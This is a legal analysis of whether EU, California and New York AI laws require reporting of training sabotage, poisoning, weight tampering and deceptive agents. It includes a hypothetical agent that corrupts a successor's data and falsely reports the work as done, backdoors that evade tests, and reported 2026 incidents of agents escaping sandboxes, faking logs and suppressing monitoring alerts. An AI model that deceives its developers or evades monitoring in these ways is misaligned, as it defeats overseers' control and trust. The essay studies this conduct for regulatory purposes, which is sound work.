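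On the wording alone, a developer that refused to report on day 40 would have the better argument. The exclusions are in binding articles, while the Commission's account of the lifecycle rests on recitals and on guidelines that do not bind providers. The legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites Court of Justice rulings that a recital cannot depart from the provisions of its own act. But only that court can settle the question, and until it does, the Commission will enforce the Act according to its guidelines. A developer that plans to release its model in the EU should therefore treat Article 55 as applying from day 3. A developer that never intends to release its model there has a much stronger case that it is not covered, wherever its offices are.

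A company can also place a model on the market by using it internally. The guidelines give the example of a model that runs internal processes the company needs to supply others with a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the Union. Pistillo goes further and argues that a developer places its own model on the market when it builds the model into an internal system and puts that system to work, though he describes the Act's application to internal use as an open question. His argument would not apply to Case A, where nobody has used the half-trained model. It could apply to Case D, because the agent was already preparing data for a model the developer presumably meant to sell. If the developer also sells the agent's underlying model in the EU, that model is on the market anyway.

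Article 2(6) separately exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. The Act doesn't define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats controlled laboratory-scale work differently from work to develop or scale up a product. A $600 million run for a commercial model is clearly product-oriented. Small models that researchers backdoor to study how backdoors behave would fit the exemption much better.

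Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with their duties, and the guidelines apply this deadline to the model's whole lifecycle. If someone sabotages further training of such a model in late 2026, the provider can argue that Article 55 doesn't yet require a report.

In Case D, the agent may have corrupted the successor's data before the successor's large pre-training run began. At that point, the successor's operation count was zero and its lifecycle had not started, even on the Commission's broad view. If the engineer noticed the corruption then, coverage would depend on the agent's own model. If the run had already started on the corrupted data, the successor would also be in its lifecycle.

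## California's clauses that require harm

The first and third clauses of California's definition of a critical safety incident require a death or bodily injury, so they do not cover Cases A, B and C, in which nobody was injured. The second clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. That harm can include property damage, so the developer that lost $133 million in Case A has to look at this clause more closely. The wording of all three clauses still matters, because on slightly different facts, such as one injured user or a much more expensive run, the duty to report would depend on a few disputed words.

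### The clause on weights

The first clause covers unauthorised access to the weights, modification of them or exfiltration of them, if it results in death or bodily injury. One victim is enough, and the injury doesn't have to be serious, whereas the definition of catastrophic risk counts only deaths and serious injuries. The victim can also be someone inside the company. Suppose an intruder alters the weights of a model that a hospital uses to check prescriptions, and the altered model approves a dose that injures one patient. The developer would have to report that. If the altered model instead destroyed $900 million worth of hospital records and hurt nobody, the first clause would not apply.

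### Whether corrupted data or code modifies the weights

Only the intruder in Case C edits the weights directly. In Cases A and B, the tampering affects the weights through the developer's own training program. Someone who corrupts the code or data may still have modified the weights indirectly.

The best argument for treating a tampered training run as a modification of the model comes from elsewhere in the statute. Its rules for counting computing power list fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" of an existing model. The word "other" implies that fine-tuning is itself a modification, and fine-tuning consists of running a training program on selected data. If training on good data modifies a model, so does training on poisoned data. The statute also requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by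 "internal or external parties". An insider who can edit the training code has little need to touch the weight files, so a reading that covered only direct changes to those files would leave out one of the easiest ways for an insider to do the damage.

A developer could reply that access, modification and exfiltration are all things people do to a stored file, so "modification" should be read here as changing a stored file. The passage on computing power refers to modifications of a model by its developer, which differ from unauthorised modification of "the model weights". If everything that influences training modifies the weights, as the broad reading holds, then a badly labelled data file does too, and only the word "unauthorized" keeps ordinary mistakes out of the clause.

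The weights in Case A exist from the start of the run, and training changes them at every step. After day 20, each step changed them in a way the developer had not approved. The developer might also argue that the employee had nothing to modify because the weights never existed in a correct form after day 20, but this argument is weaker for these reasons.

The broad reading seems right for Case A, where the employee used the training program much as an intruder might use a script. Case B is harder, because the developer's software collected the pages and trained on them with the developer's permission. A court could call the result unauthorised only if it held that this permission did not extend to what the outsider had hidden in the pages. That view is reasonable, since a baker who accepts a delivery of flour has not agreed to contaminated flour, but the statute does not settle the question.

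### Whether the harm requirement applies to access

One could argue that Case C is reportable because "that results in death or bodily injury" qualifies only exfiltration, the last of the three acts. The intruder's access and modification would then be reportable even though nobody was hurt. Courts have a rule of thumb, the last-antecedent rule, that a qualifying phrase normally applies only to the words just before it. They sometimes treat a comma before the phrase as a sign that it applies to the whole list, but this clause has no comma there.

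But in the official text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the harm requirement directly follows "the model weights of a frontier model", not "exfiltration". The clause lists the three acts first, and a comma after "exfiltration of" closes the list, so all three share that object. If the harm requirement covered only exfiltration, the object would apply to all three acts but the phrase right after it to only one.

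The verb also rules out the weights as its subject, because "results" is singular. The subject could be "a frontier model", but the clause would then cover only models that had themselves resulted in death or injury, which is an odd rule and would exclude Case C anyway. That leaves the whole list, which takes a singular verb because "or" joins its items.

The narrow reading would also make the harm requirement almost useless. An outsider must get access to weights to copy them, so if access were reportable without harm, nearly every theft would be too. The requirement would matter only for people who had permission to read the weights but not to take them. It would also be strange if a company had to report unauthorized access that harmed no one, but had to report stolen weights only if someone died.

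### How the bill changed

Earlier versions of the bill support the same conclusion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill as it then stood, with no harm requirement in its clause on weights.

| | Bill before the July hearing | Enacted in September |
|---|---|---|
| Clause on weights | No harm required | Death or bodily injury |
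| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception clause | No increase in risk required | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophic risk: people | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 |
| Catastrophic risk: money | Over $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, ignoring lost equity value |
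| Catastrophic risk: cause | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability | A single incident in which a model does one of the listed things |
| Models | Foundation models | Frontier models |

Under the July text, the developer in Case C would have had to report to the Attorney General within 15 days, since an intruder had gained access to the weights and changed them. In Case A, the duty would have depended on whether corrupting the code counts as modifying the weights, or on whether the employee had also opened checkpoints without permission. The developer in Case B would have had a more plausible argument that no report was due. The July clause covered foundation models, so it wouldn't have mattered whether the run had passed 10^26 operations when the tampering happened.

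The July text would also have covered trivial events, such as an employee opening a folder of checkpoints without permission. Lawmakers may have narrowed the clause for that reason. When the bill returned to the committee on 11 September, a new analysis, again titled *SB 53* (2025), listed more than a dozen ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill to answer opponents' concerns. One was to reduce "certain categories of critical safety incidents to those that actually result in harm".

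Between the July text and the final one, only the clause on weights gained a requirement of actual harm. The clauses on catastrophic risk and loss of control already had one, and the deception clause gained only a requirement of increased risk. The September analysis must therefore refer to the clause on weights, but it does not indicate that the change affected only exfiltration. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, repeats the sentence almost word for word. The repetition adds little, because the floor analysis refers readers to the committee's analysis for details.

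Committee analyses are imperfect evidence because staff reuse old text. The September analysis still describes the $1 billion threshold as damage to "rights in money or property", although the July amendments had struck the reference to money. It also states that reporting is meant to identify potential harms before they become catastrophes, which would support a broad reading of the clause on weights. But the same sentence appears in the July analysis, written when that clause still covered break-ins that had harmed nobody. The list of amendments was new in September, so it is better evidence of what changed.

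Letters from the bill's supporters also need careful reading. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes a letter from a co-sponsor, the Secure AI Project, and allied groups that calls the reportable incidents a "tightly defined set". The letter still has developers reporting to the Attorney General, so it probably describes an earlier version of the bill. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* offers a more useful interpretation from the time. The newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI. It gives "harms resulting from unauthorized access to model weights" as an example of an incident, which applies the harm requirement to unauthorized access as well.

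California lawmakers can also write a rule that covers near misses. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 7867* reproduces a plant-safety rule that requires employers to have a procedure for investigating incidents that resulted in a major accident or "could reasonably have resulted in" one. With similar words, SB 53's clause on weights could have covered Case C. SB 53's instruction to interpret it liberally can't restore a rule that the legislature removed from the bill. The harm requirement almost certainly applies to all three acts.

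### When a catastrophic risk has come true

The second clause covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Most of its difficulty lies in the definition of catastrophic risk, which has several parts:

- The risk must be foreseeable and material.
- It must be a risk that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to the harm.
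- The harm must either kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause property damage or losses above $1 billion.
- The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the listed things.

Three kinds of model behavior count. The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of the model's developer or user.

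The definition excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful federal government activity. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

The definition covers the development and storage of a model as well as its use, so the Assembly floor analysis is too narrow when it describes reportable incidents as those that have materialised through "use".

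The clause is less clear about how much harm must have happened. Suppose a model acting alone carries out a cyberattack that could have caused $2 billion in damage, but engineers stop it after $10 million. The clause requires only "harm", without an amount, so one could argue that the risk came true in part and that the $10 million is enough. The stricter reading fits the definition better, because the risk in question is of damage above $1 billion, which didn't happen. A developer in that position would still have good reason to report, because a regulator might take the other view and an unnecessary report would be a minor problem by comparison.

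The list is deliberately limited to what a model does. In July, the bill covered a model's capacity to do dangerous things, including to "assist in a cyberattack". The final text requires the model to carry out the attack itself, with no meaningful human oversight. If the intruder in Case C had directed the break-in personally and used a frontier model only for advice, the attack would not count as the model's. The committee explained that each item on the list would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed, whereas an employee doesn't need a frontier model to sabotage a run.

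### Whether a ruined run can be the harm

One could argue that a ruined training run is itself a reportable harm. A developer that has lost months of work has suffered harm in the ordinary sense. The statute defines property as "tangible or intangible property", which probably includes the weights of a half-trained model, and the definition of catastrophic risk does not require the property to belong to someone else.

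The argument fails under the first and third clauses, which cover only death or bodily injury. The July version of the loss-of-control clause also covered property damage, but lawmakers removed that wording. Under the July text, a developer would have had to report a model that escaped its control and ruined a run, whether the loss was $133 million or $1 million.

SB 53 has a second definition of a critical safety incident, in its section protecting whistleblowers, that does include property. In both AGORA's copy of the act and FindLaw's copy of the Labor Code, it covers unauthorised interference with weights that results in death, bodily injury, "or damage to, or loss of, property". It sets no minimum amount of damage or loss, so the altered checkpoint in Case C would probably qualify. But the section uses this definition only to identify the employees it protects, who are those responsible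 for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not create a duty to report an incident to the state.

The difference may be a drafting slip, since both definitions are in the same act and otherwise match closely. But a court would be unlikely to add "property" to the reporting definition, because the legislature included the word in only one of the two. A company facing a civil penalty could also fairly expect the court to apply the definition that governs reports.

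Under the second clause, the $133 million loss in Case A is about 13% of the $1 billion threshold, and even the whole $600 million budget would fall short. It's also debatable whether all of this is damage to *property*, because much of it is spending on computing time the developer has already used. The July phrase "rights in money" would have covered that spending more clearly. The developer could still measure the damage to the weights by the cost of recreating them, which is also $133 million.

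If the run had cost $5.4 billion, nine times as much, losing 20 of its 90 days would have cost $1.2 billion, which is above the threshold. The developer still wouldn't have to report the loss, because an employee caused it and no frontier model did any of the listed things. The corrupted model ended up with the wrong weights, but it did not attack anyone, steal anything or evade control. Reading "evading the control of its frontier developer" to cover a model that is no longer learning what its developer intended would stretch the definition, which refers to something a model does.

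The answer could change if an AI agent, rather than an employee, caused the $1.2 billion loss. If the agent ran on a frontier model and worked without meaningful human oversight, the developer would have to decide whether it had evaded control or carried out a cyberattack, a term the act doesn't define. Deliberately destroying property, which would be vandalism if a human did it, is not on the list of crimes. An agent that got around its restrictions to reach the training code would fit the wording much better than one that misused access it already had. If the conduct did fit, the developer could best argue that the legislature was concerned about threats to the public, not companies' own losses. The text has no such limit, so the developer should expect to report.

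The "single incident" requirement affects whether smaller losses can be added together. An employee who sabotaged nine runs like the one in Case A, months apart, would destroy $1.2 billion of work in total. Under the July text, those losses could have counted together as one "scheme, or course of conduct". Lawmakers removed those words, so the nine acts are probably separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

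Section 22757.16 provides that a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property, so a fall in the developer's share price can't make up the difference. If news of the sabotage in Case A cut the developer's market value by $3 billion, the loss for this purpose would still be $133 million. The exclusion suggests that some other financial losses count, since there would be little reason to exclude equity if the act covered only physical damage. Profits that the developer expected to earn from an earlier release are harder to call property, because it never had them.

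### Loss of control

The third clause covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The act doesn't define loss of control, but the committee's September analysis describes it as a model operating harmfully without the direct control of a human overseer. On that description, the clause concerns how a model behaves, not who holds its files. Treating stolen weights as a loss of control would also make the exfiltration part of the first clause largely redundant.

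A backdoor is a less clear case. Whoever plants one can make the model do things its developer doesn't know about and can't easily prevent. If a released model injured someone after a user typed the trigger, a regulator could reasonably call that a loss of control, even if no one had modified the weights in the statutory sense.

### Results in Cases A, B and C

In Case A, the developer doesn't have to report under any of the three clauses. The employee probably modified the weights without authority, and the model had passed 10^26 operations before anyone found the change, so only the injury required by the first clause is missing. An injury is very unlikely to follow, because the developer stopped the run and nobody had used the model. The second clause doesn't apply because the loss is too small and a human caused it.

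Case B also falls outside the three clauses, but a change in the facts could more easily bring it within them. If the auditor had missed the backdoor and the released model had later injured one person, the second clause still would not apply. The developer's duty to report would depend on whether planting web pages counts as an unauthorised modification of the weights, or whether the hidden behaviour counts as a loss of control. Both points are arguable, and a developer that waited for certainty could easily miss the 15-day deadline. It should write down its view on both while the audit is fresh.

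Case C comes closest to the wording of the first clause. An intruder used stolen credentials to access the weights and changed them directly, so no theory of indirect modification is needed. If the model counts as a frontier model, only the injury is missing, because the integrity check worked. If the intruder had instead taken a complete copy of the weights, the developer would have lost control of a file that might be worth more than the whole run, but California still would not require a report under these clauses until someone was hurt.

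## The clause on deceptive models in California and New York

Nobody has to be hurt for the *deception clause* to apply, in California or in New York. In AGORA's copy of the California act, it has five parts:

- The actor must be a frontier model.
- The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer.
- It must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It must do so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
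- The manner in which it does so must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The agent in Case D could meet all five. Cases A and C fail at the start, because the deceivers are people.

### Who deceives whom

Case A falls outside the clause, which covers deception by a frontier model. The employee subverts the company's controls, in any ordinary sense, by hiding a change to the code from colleagues, but the half-trained model that the employee corrupted deceived nobody.

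The answer is less clear if the employee told an AI agent to make the change and forge the review record. The clause doesn't require the model to act on its own initiative. The legislature could have included such a condition, as it did in the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers cyberattacks and crimes only if they happen with "no meaningful human oversight". The developer therefore can't dismiss the clause just because a human gave the order. It could more plausibly argue that the risk hadn't increased enough, since an agent that obeys a dishonest employee is less alarming than one that lies unprompted.

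The model must also deceive its own developer. If the developer in Case D had rented the agent from another AI company, the agent would have deceived a customer. The clause covers only subversion of the controls or monitoring "of its frontier developer", meaning the company that trained the model, so probably neither company would have to report under it. The definition of catastrophic risk is wider on this point and includes a model that evades the control of its developer "or user". Because the deception clause omits users, the same sabotage could be reportable at a laboratory that uses its own agents but not at one that rents them.

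### What counts as deception

The act doesn't define "deceptive techniques". An agent that reports an unfinished job as finished may be deceiving its developer or simply be wrong, because models often make false statements about their own work. In Case D, the investigator should look for signs that the agent had the correct information when it gave the false report. For example, its working notes might record the corruption, or it might have altered only files nobody usually checks.

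The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a policy think tank's summary, describes the clause as covering a model "deliberately evading developer safeguards". The word "deliberately" is not in the act, and nobody knows how to prove a model's intention the way a court infers a person's. Still, the clause requires that a model use the techniques *to* subvert something, so an accidental falsehood shouldn't count. It seems reasonable to require evidence that the false report helped keep the developer from noticing what its checks were meant to catch, without trying to settle whether the agent had a motive.

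The developer in Case D might argue that a status report is ordinary work, so falsifying one doesn't subvert monitoring. This argument is weak if the staff relied on such reports to check the data. They had no other check until an engineer compared the report with the files.

A model can also subvert controls without deceiving anyone, for example by breaking through a network restriction and leaving the evidence in the logs. If it deletes the log entry, it has used deception. The deception doesn't have to succeed for long, since "to subvert" describes an aim and a developer can only report deception it has discovered.

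### Tests that invite deception

The exception for evaluations protects developers that test whether their models will deceive them. Engineers might give an agent an easy chance to corrupt some data, to see whether it does so and lies about it. If it does, the developer doesn't have to report the lie. The agent in Case D was doing real work, so the exception doesn't apply.

"This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls, so the exception doesn't cover tests of other abilities. If a model secretly alters the file that records its score on a mathematics test, it has deceived its developer during an evaluation, but nobody designed that evaluation to elicit deception. The exception applies only to the deception clause, so if a model escaped control and injured someone during a test, the incident would still be reportable under the clause on loss of control.

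### Increased compared with what

In Case D, the requirement of increased risk is the hardest to apply. Evading the developer's control is already on the list of conduct that can give rise to a catastrophic risk, so that part is easy. But the developer must also judge whether the agent's deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophic harm.

The word "materially" could refer to a relative or an absolute increase in risk. Suppose a developer thought that its model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe within a year and now thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000. The risk is ten times as high, but it has risen by only 0.009 percentage points. If another developer's estimate goes from 2% to 3%, the risk is one and a half times as high, but the rise is more than 100 times larger than the first developer's. Both increases look material when the harm is this severe.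 Few developers could defend such precise estimates.

They also need a baseline to compare the new risk with, and the act doesn't specify one. The obvious candidate is the developer's most recent assessment. A large developer's safety framework has to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use, and the developer must send the state summaries of its assessments, normally every three months. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53 led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management but lets government bodies verify what they claim.

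This baseline creates a bad incentive, because a more pessimistic published assessment makes it easier to avoid a report. A developer that had already assumed its model might lie can say that the incident only confirmed its assessment, while one that had assumed its model was honest would have to admit a large increase in risk.

Another limitation is that the thresholds measure what a model *can* do. A developer may argue that a model below all of its thresholds can't cause a catastrophe, however much it lies. That is a good argument if the thresholds are sound, but if they are too high, the developer is using its own mistake to excuse itself from reporting.

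There may be no published assessment to use. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments that covered loss of control but had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Frontier developers below the revenue threshold don't have to write a framework.

Another possible baseline is the same model behaving honestly. Compared with that, almost any serious deception increases the risk, because safeguards depend on accurate information. The requirement would then exclude very little, even though lawmakers added it to narrow the clause.

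The word "demonstrates" suggests a better approach, in which deception can count by revealing that the risk was higher than the developer had reason to believe, even if it didn't cause the increase. The developer should report if knowing beforehand what the agent would do would have led it to assess the risk as higher or add safeguards. This test also works for a developer that had already warned that models may lie, because a general warning is different from knowing that this model has forged records and got past a particular check.

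In Case D, the increase could come from the successor or from the agent itself. The successor's contribution depends on what the corrupted data would have taught it. Even if that is small, the developer may have given copies of the agent other jobs, such as reviewing code for security flaws or watching other agents. An agent that forged records to get past its overseers in one job might do the same in others. The developer should therefore probably report it even if the data was harmless. A single false "done" covering a few careless errors probably isn't enough.

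### A backdoor that stays quiet during tests

The model in Case B gave ordinary answers in every test until an auditor tried the trigger phrase. We assume that it is large enough to count as a frontier model. It is harder to decide whether this model used deceptive techniques than it is in Case D, because an outsider planted the behaviour and the model may never have said anything false.

Developers test models to find dangerous behaviour before release, so testing is one of their controls. A backdoored model passes those tests while keeping the dangerous behaviour, which gives its developer a false belief about it. Someone who thinks Case B is reportable can add that the clause mentions no state of mind, and that California's act, unlike New York's, calls for a liberal interpretation. On this view, a hidden trigger is a technique for concealment.

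In Case B, the outsider, rather than the model, deceives the developer. The outsider chose the technique and aimed to get past the developer's checks. The model doesn't respond to the developer's scrutiny at all. It gives an ordinary answer to an ordinary prompt, and would give the same answer to any user who didn't type the trigger phrase. Containing the result of the outsider's deception doesn't by itself mean that the model used deception.

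The answer changes if the poisoner trained the model to recognise tests and behave well only during them, because the model is then responding to the developer's scrutiny, regardless of who trained it to. It also changes if the hidden behaviour itself deceives the developer, such as by sending a false report to monitoring software whenever the trigger appears. An investigator should therefore record exactly what triggers the backdoor and what the model then does.

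The developer might also rely on the evaluation exception, because an audit exposed the backdoor. An auditor who searches for hidden behaviour is running a test to draw it out, and developers that had to report every backdoor they found would have a reason to search less thoroughly. But the exception depends on where the deception took place, not on where the developer discovered it. If the model deceived its developer, it did so in earlier tests, and the exception covers those only if someone designed them to elicit deception.

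That argument defeats the exception only if the model's earlier good behaviour was deceptive. It wasn't deceptive if the backdoor responds to a plain trigger phrase, so the developer in Case B probably doesn't have to report. The developer probably does have to report if the backdoor recognises tests and the hidden behaviour is dangerous enough to increase catastrophic risk.

### How the 2026 incidents tested the wording

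In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off filters that normally stop them. The models escaped their isolated test environment and reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

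SB 53's exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed this test to elicit hacking, so KQED's conclusion that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation is too broad. It is still doubtful that the break-in itself met the clause, because the use of stolen credentials deceived Hugging Face, which had not developed the models.

Evidence of deception aimed at OpenAI appeared later. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, had found that agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs fits "deceptive techniques" well, and a test of hacking skill does not excuse it. But METR and its fellow investigators at Redwood Research had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so they could not determine how far the faked logs had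 defeated the company's monitoring.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. After the METR report came out later that month, the office still maintained in a statement to Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why faked logs fall outside the deception clause. Snow's remark is an official's opinion and does not bind a court.

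The office's position is easiest to defend on the requirement of increased risk. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five datasets of customer content and reported no impact on other customer-facing models or data, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. That is far less than $1 billion in damage. But hundreds of agents had carried out a cyberattack without human direction, and OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". The clause requires evidence of risk, so the small loss doesn't settle whether the incident had to be reported. On the public evidence, the argument for reporting looks stronger than the office allowed.

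Two later incidents took place outside evaluations. In one, on 20 September, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its isolated environment and reached an external chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours. The exception for evaluations can't apply to such a training run, but an agent that gets past a network restriction without hiding its actions has not used deception.

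The other incident is closer to Case D. In October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Suppressing an alert so that staff believe nothing has happened would fit the clause. But the clause covers a model that *uses* deceptive techniques, so the developer's duty would depend on whether an agent had suppressed an alert in this way, and on the increase in risk.

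### Whether anyone filed a report

Press coverage of the Hugging Face breach mentions no SB 53 report by OpenAI or any other developer. That doesn't prove nobody filed one, because California keeps these reports out of its public records. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that could describe many kinds of contact.

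At the August hearing of the committee she chairs, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI has since called for a stronger law that would require developers to monitor models in training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### The Attorney General's suit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The complaint opens by alleging that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and obstructed the state's investigation.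 These opening allegations do not include a failure to file an incident report.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices (Lecher 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The word "unlawful" could let the state use a breach of another statute, such as SB 53, to prove its case. But the state would then have to show that an incident was reportable, and its own emergency office had denied that the Hugging Face incident was. Bonta's approach avoids that requirement.

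According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public when the state sued, IBTimes UK reports, and the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks. The complaint also uses "loss of control" much more broadly than the clause in SB 53, which requires death or bodily injury.

The complaint's allegation that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" would also have made the deception clause awkward for the state to use. Foreseeability helps to show that OpenAI should have prevented the attack, but under SB 53 OpenAI could have cited it to argue that the attack demonstrated no *increase* in risk, because the danger was already known.

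The state is seeking an injunction, an order to abate the alleged nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation. No court has tested the allegations. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

The suit's legal basis would fit Case D poorly, because public nuisance concerns harm or danger to the public and the agent's deception stayed inside the company. The Unfair Competition Law might still apply if the developer had publicly promised monitoring it didn't have.

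## New York's narrowed definition

New York now defines a critical safety incident in the same four clauses as California, so the four cases should have the same outcome in both states. But the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required reports of several kinds of tampering that hurt nobody, as long as the event showed that the risk of a disaster had increased. Lawmakers replaced that text in 2026 as part of a deal with Governor Hochul.

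### The 2025 definition

Under the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), developers had to report a "safety incident". A known case of *critical harm* counted. So did any of the following events, if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user"
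- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls, "including controls limiting the ability to modify a frontier model"
- unauthorised use of a frontier model

Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. The harm had to come from a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. It also had to result either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

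Only a "large developer" had to report, meaning a company that had already trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million on computing for such models. If the run in Case A was the company's first at that scale, the company did not have to report it, regardless of what the employee did. The rest of this comparison assumes that the company had already trained a frontier model.

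### Whether wasted computing is evidence of danger

The item on weights fits Case A poorly, because the employee changed the training code and that item's list doesn't include modification. The item on controls fits better. If the company required a second engineer to approve changes and the employee bypassed that rule, an administrative control on modifying the model failed. The bill didn't define a "critical" failure, but one that went unnoticed for 20 days and cost $133 million is hard to call minor.

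Under this definition, a company that let engineers change the training code without any review might have nothing to report, because it had no control that could fail.

The developer would then have had to connect the wasted computing to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The corrupted model itself provides little evidence of that risk, because it is probably less capable than intended and the developer has thrown it away. Any evidence of increased risk would have had to come from what the sabotage revealed about the company. The wording allowed for that, because the test was whether the incident occurred "in such a way" as to provide the evidence, and the future harm didn't have to come from the damaged model.

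An employee who can secretly ruin a run might also be able to plant something dangerous in one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer had estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that an employee would attempt this within a year and a 5% chance that the change would get past review, for a combined chance of 1 in 20,000. On day 40 it learns that a hidden change survived for 20 days, and it raises the 5% to 60%. The combined chance is now about 1 in 1,700, twelve times as high. The absolute risk is still tiny, because few such attempts would ever kill 100 people. But the 2025 text required only "an increased risk", whereas today's deception clause requires a material increase.

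A developer could fairly object that, on this reasoning, every failed control is evidence of danger, so the requirement would exclude almost nothing. A more workable approach is to ask what else the failed control protected. If the same approval rule guarded the filter that keeps weapons research out of the training data, the employee's success shows that a colleague could have loosened the filter too, and the developer could prove it from its logs. If the employee misused a script that only schedules jobs, the evidence shows little more than that someone can waste the company's money.

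"Demonstrable" seems to require facts that an outsider could check, rather than a general worry about disloyal staff. The developer also had to state in its report why the incident qualified. On this reading, Case A would have been reportable in the first situation and probably not in the second. A developer that had recorded only the lost money could not have known which situation applied.

### The other three cases under the 2025 text

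Case C would have been much easier, because the intruder had unauthorised access to the weights, which the bill listed by name. Someone who can overwrite a checkpoint can often also copy it, and a thief could run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards. The integrity check detected the alteration, but it can't detect copying. The developer's best reply would have been that a half-trained model can't yet help anyone build a weapon, and that an early checkpoint may not be a frontier model. If the checkpoint came from late in the run, the developer would probably have had to report the incident. Under the present text, it has to report only if someone dies or is injured.

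The outsider in Case B never touched the weights, but the developer's data filter let the poisoned pages through, so a technical control failed. The audit was also a control, and it worked. Since the bill referred to the failure of "any" control, a good audit wouldn't necessarily make up for a bad filter, though it would help the developer argue that the failure wasn't critical. The result would then have depended on what the backdoor did. A model that hides flaws in software for power stations is evidence of a coming disaster, unlike one that writes gibberish after a trigger phrase.

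The agent in Case D fits the earlier definition's item on autonomous behaviour, since nobody asked it to corrupt the successor's data. It would have met that item even if it had openly admitted what it did, whereas today's clause requires deception. The remaining question, whether the episode was evidence of critical harm to come, would have been easier to answer than in Case A because the agent itself was misbehaving and the developer might be running many copies of it.

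The 2025 text also covered more kinds of crime than today's definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out the destruction of property. If an agent acting alone had deliberately destroyed $1.2 billion of its developer's work, that would itself have been critical harm under the 2025 bill, provided that the same act by a human would have been a crime of intent, because the bill didn't exclude a developer's own losses.

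The bill also did not exempt tests. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July 2026, California's emergency office concluded that the event fell below SB 53's threshold. OpenAI would have found that conclusion much harder to defend under New York's 2025 definition. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was both autonomous behaviour and evidence that the models could commit serious crimes unsupervised.

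The earlier definition was so broad that its item on autonomous behaviour, read alone, would have covered an agent that tidied a folder without being asked. Only the requirement of "demonstrable evidence" excluded trivial events. That term was undefined, and a developer would have had 72 hours to decide what it meant.

### The bargain between the governor and the legislature

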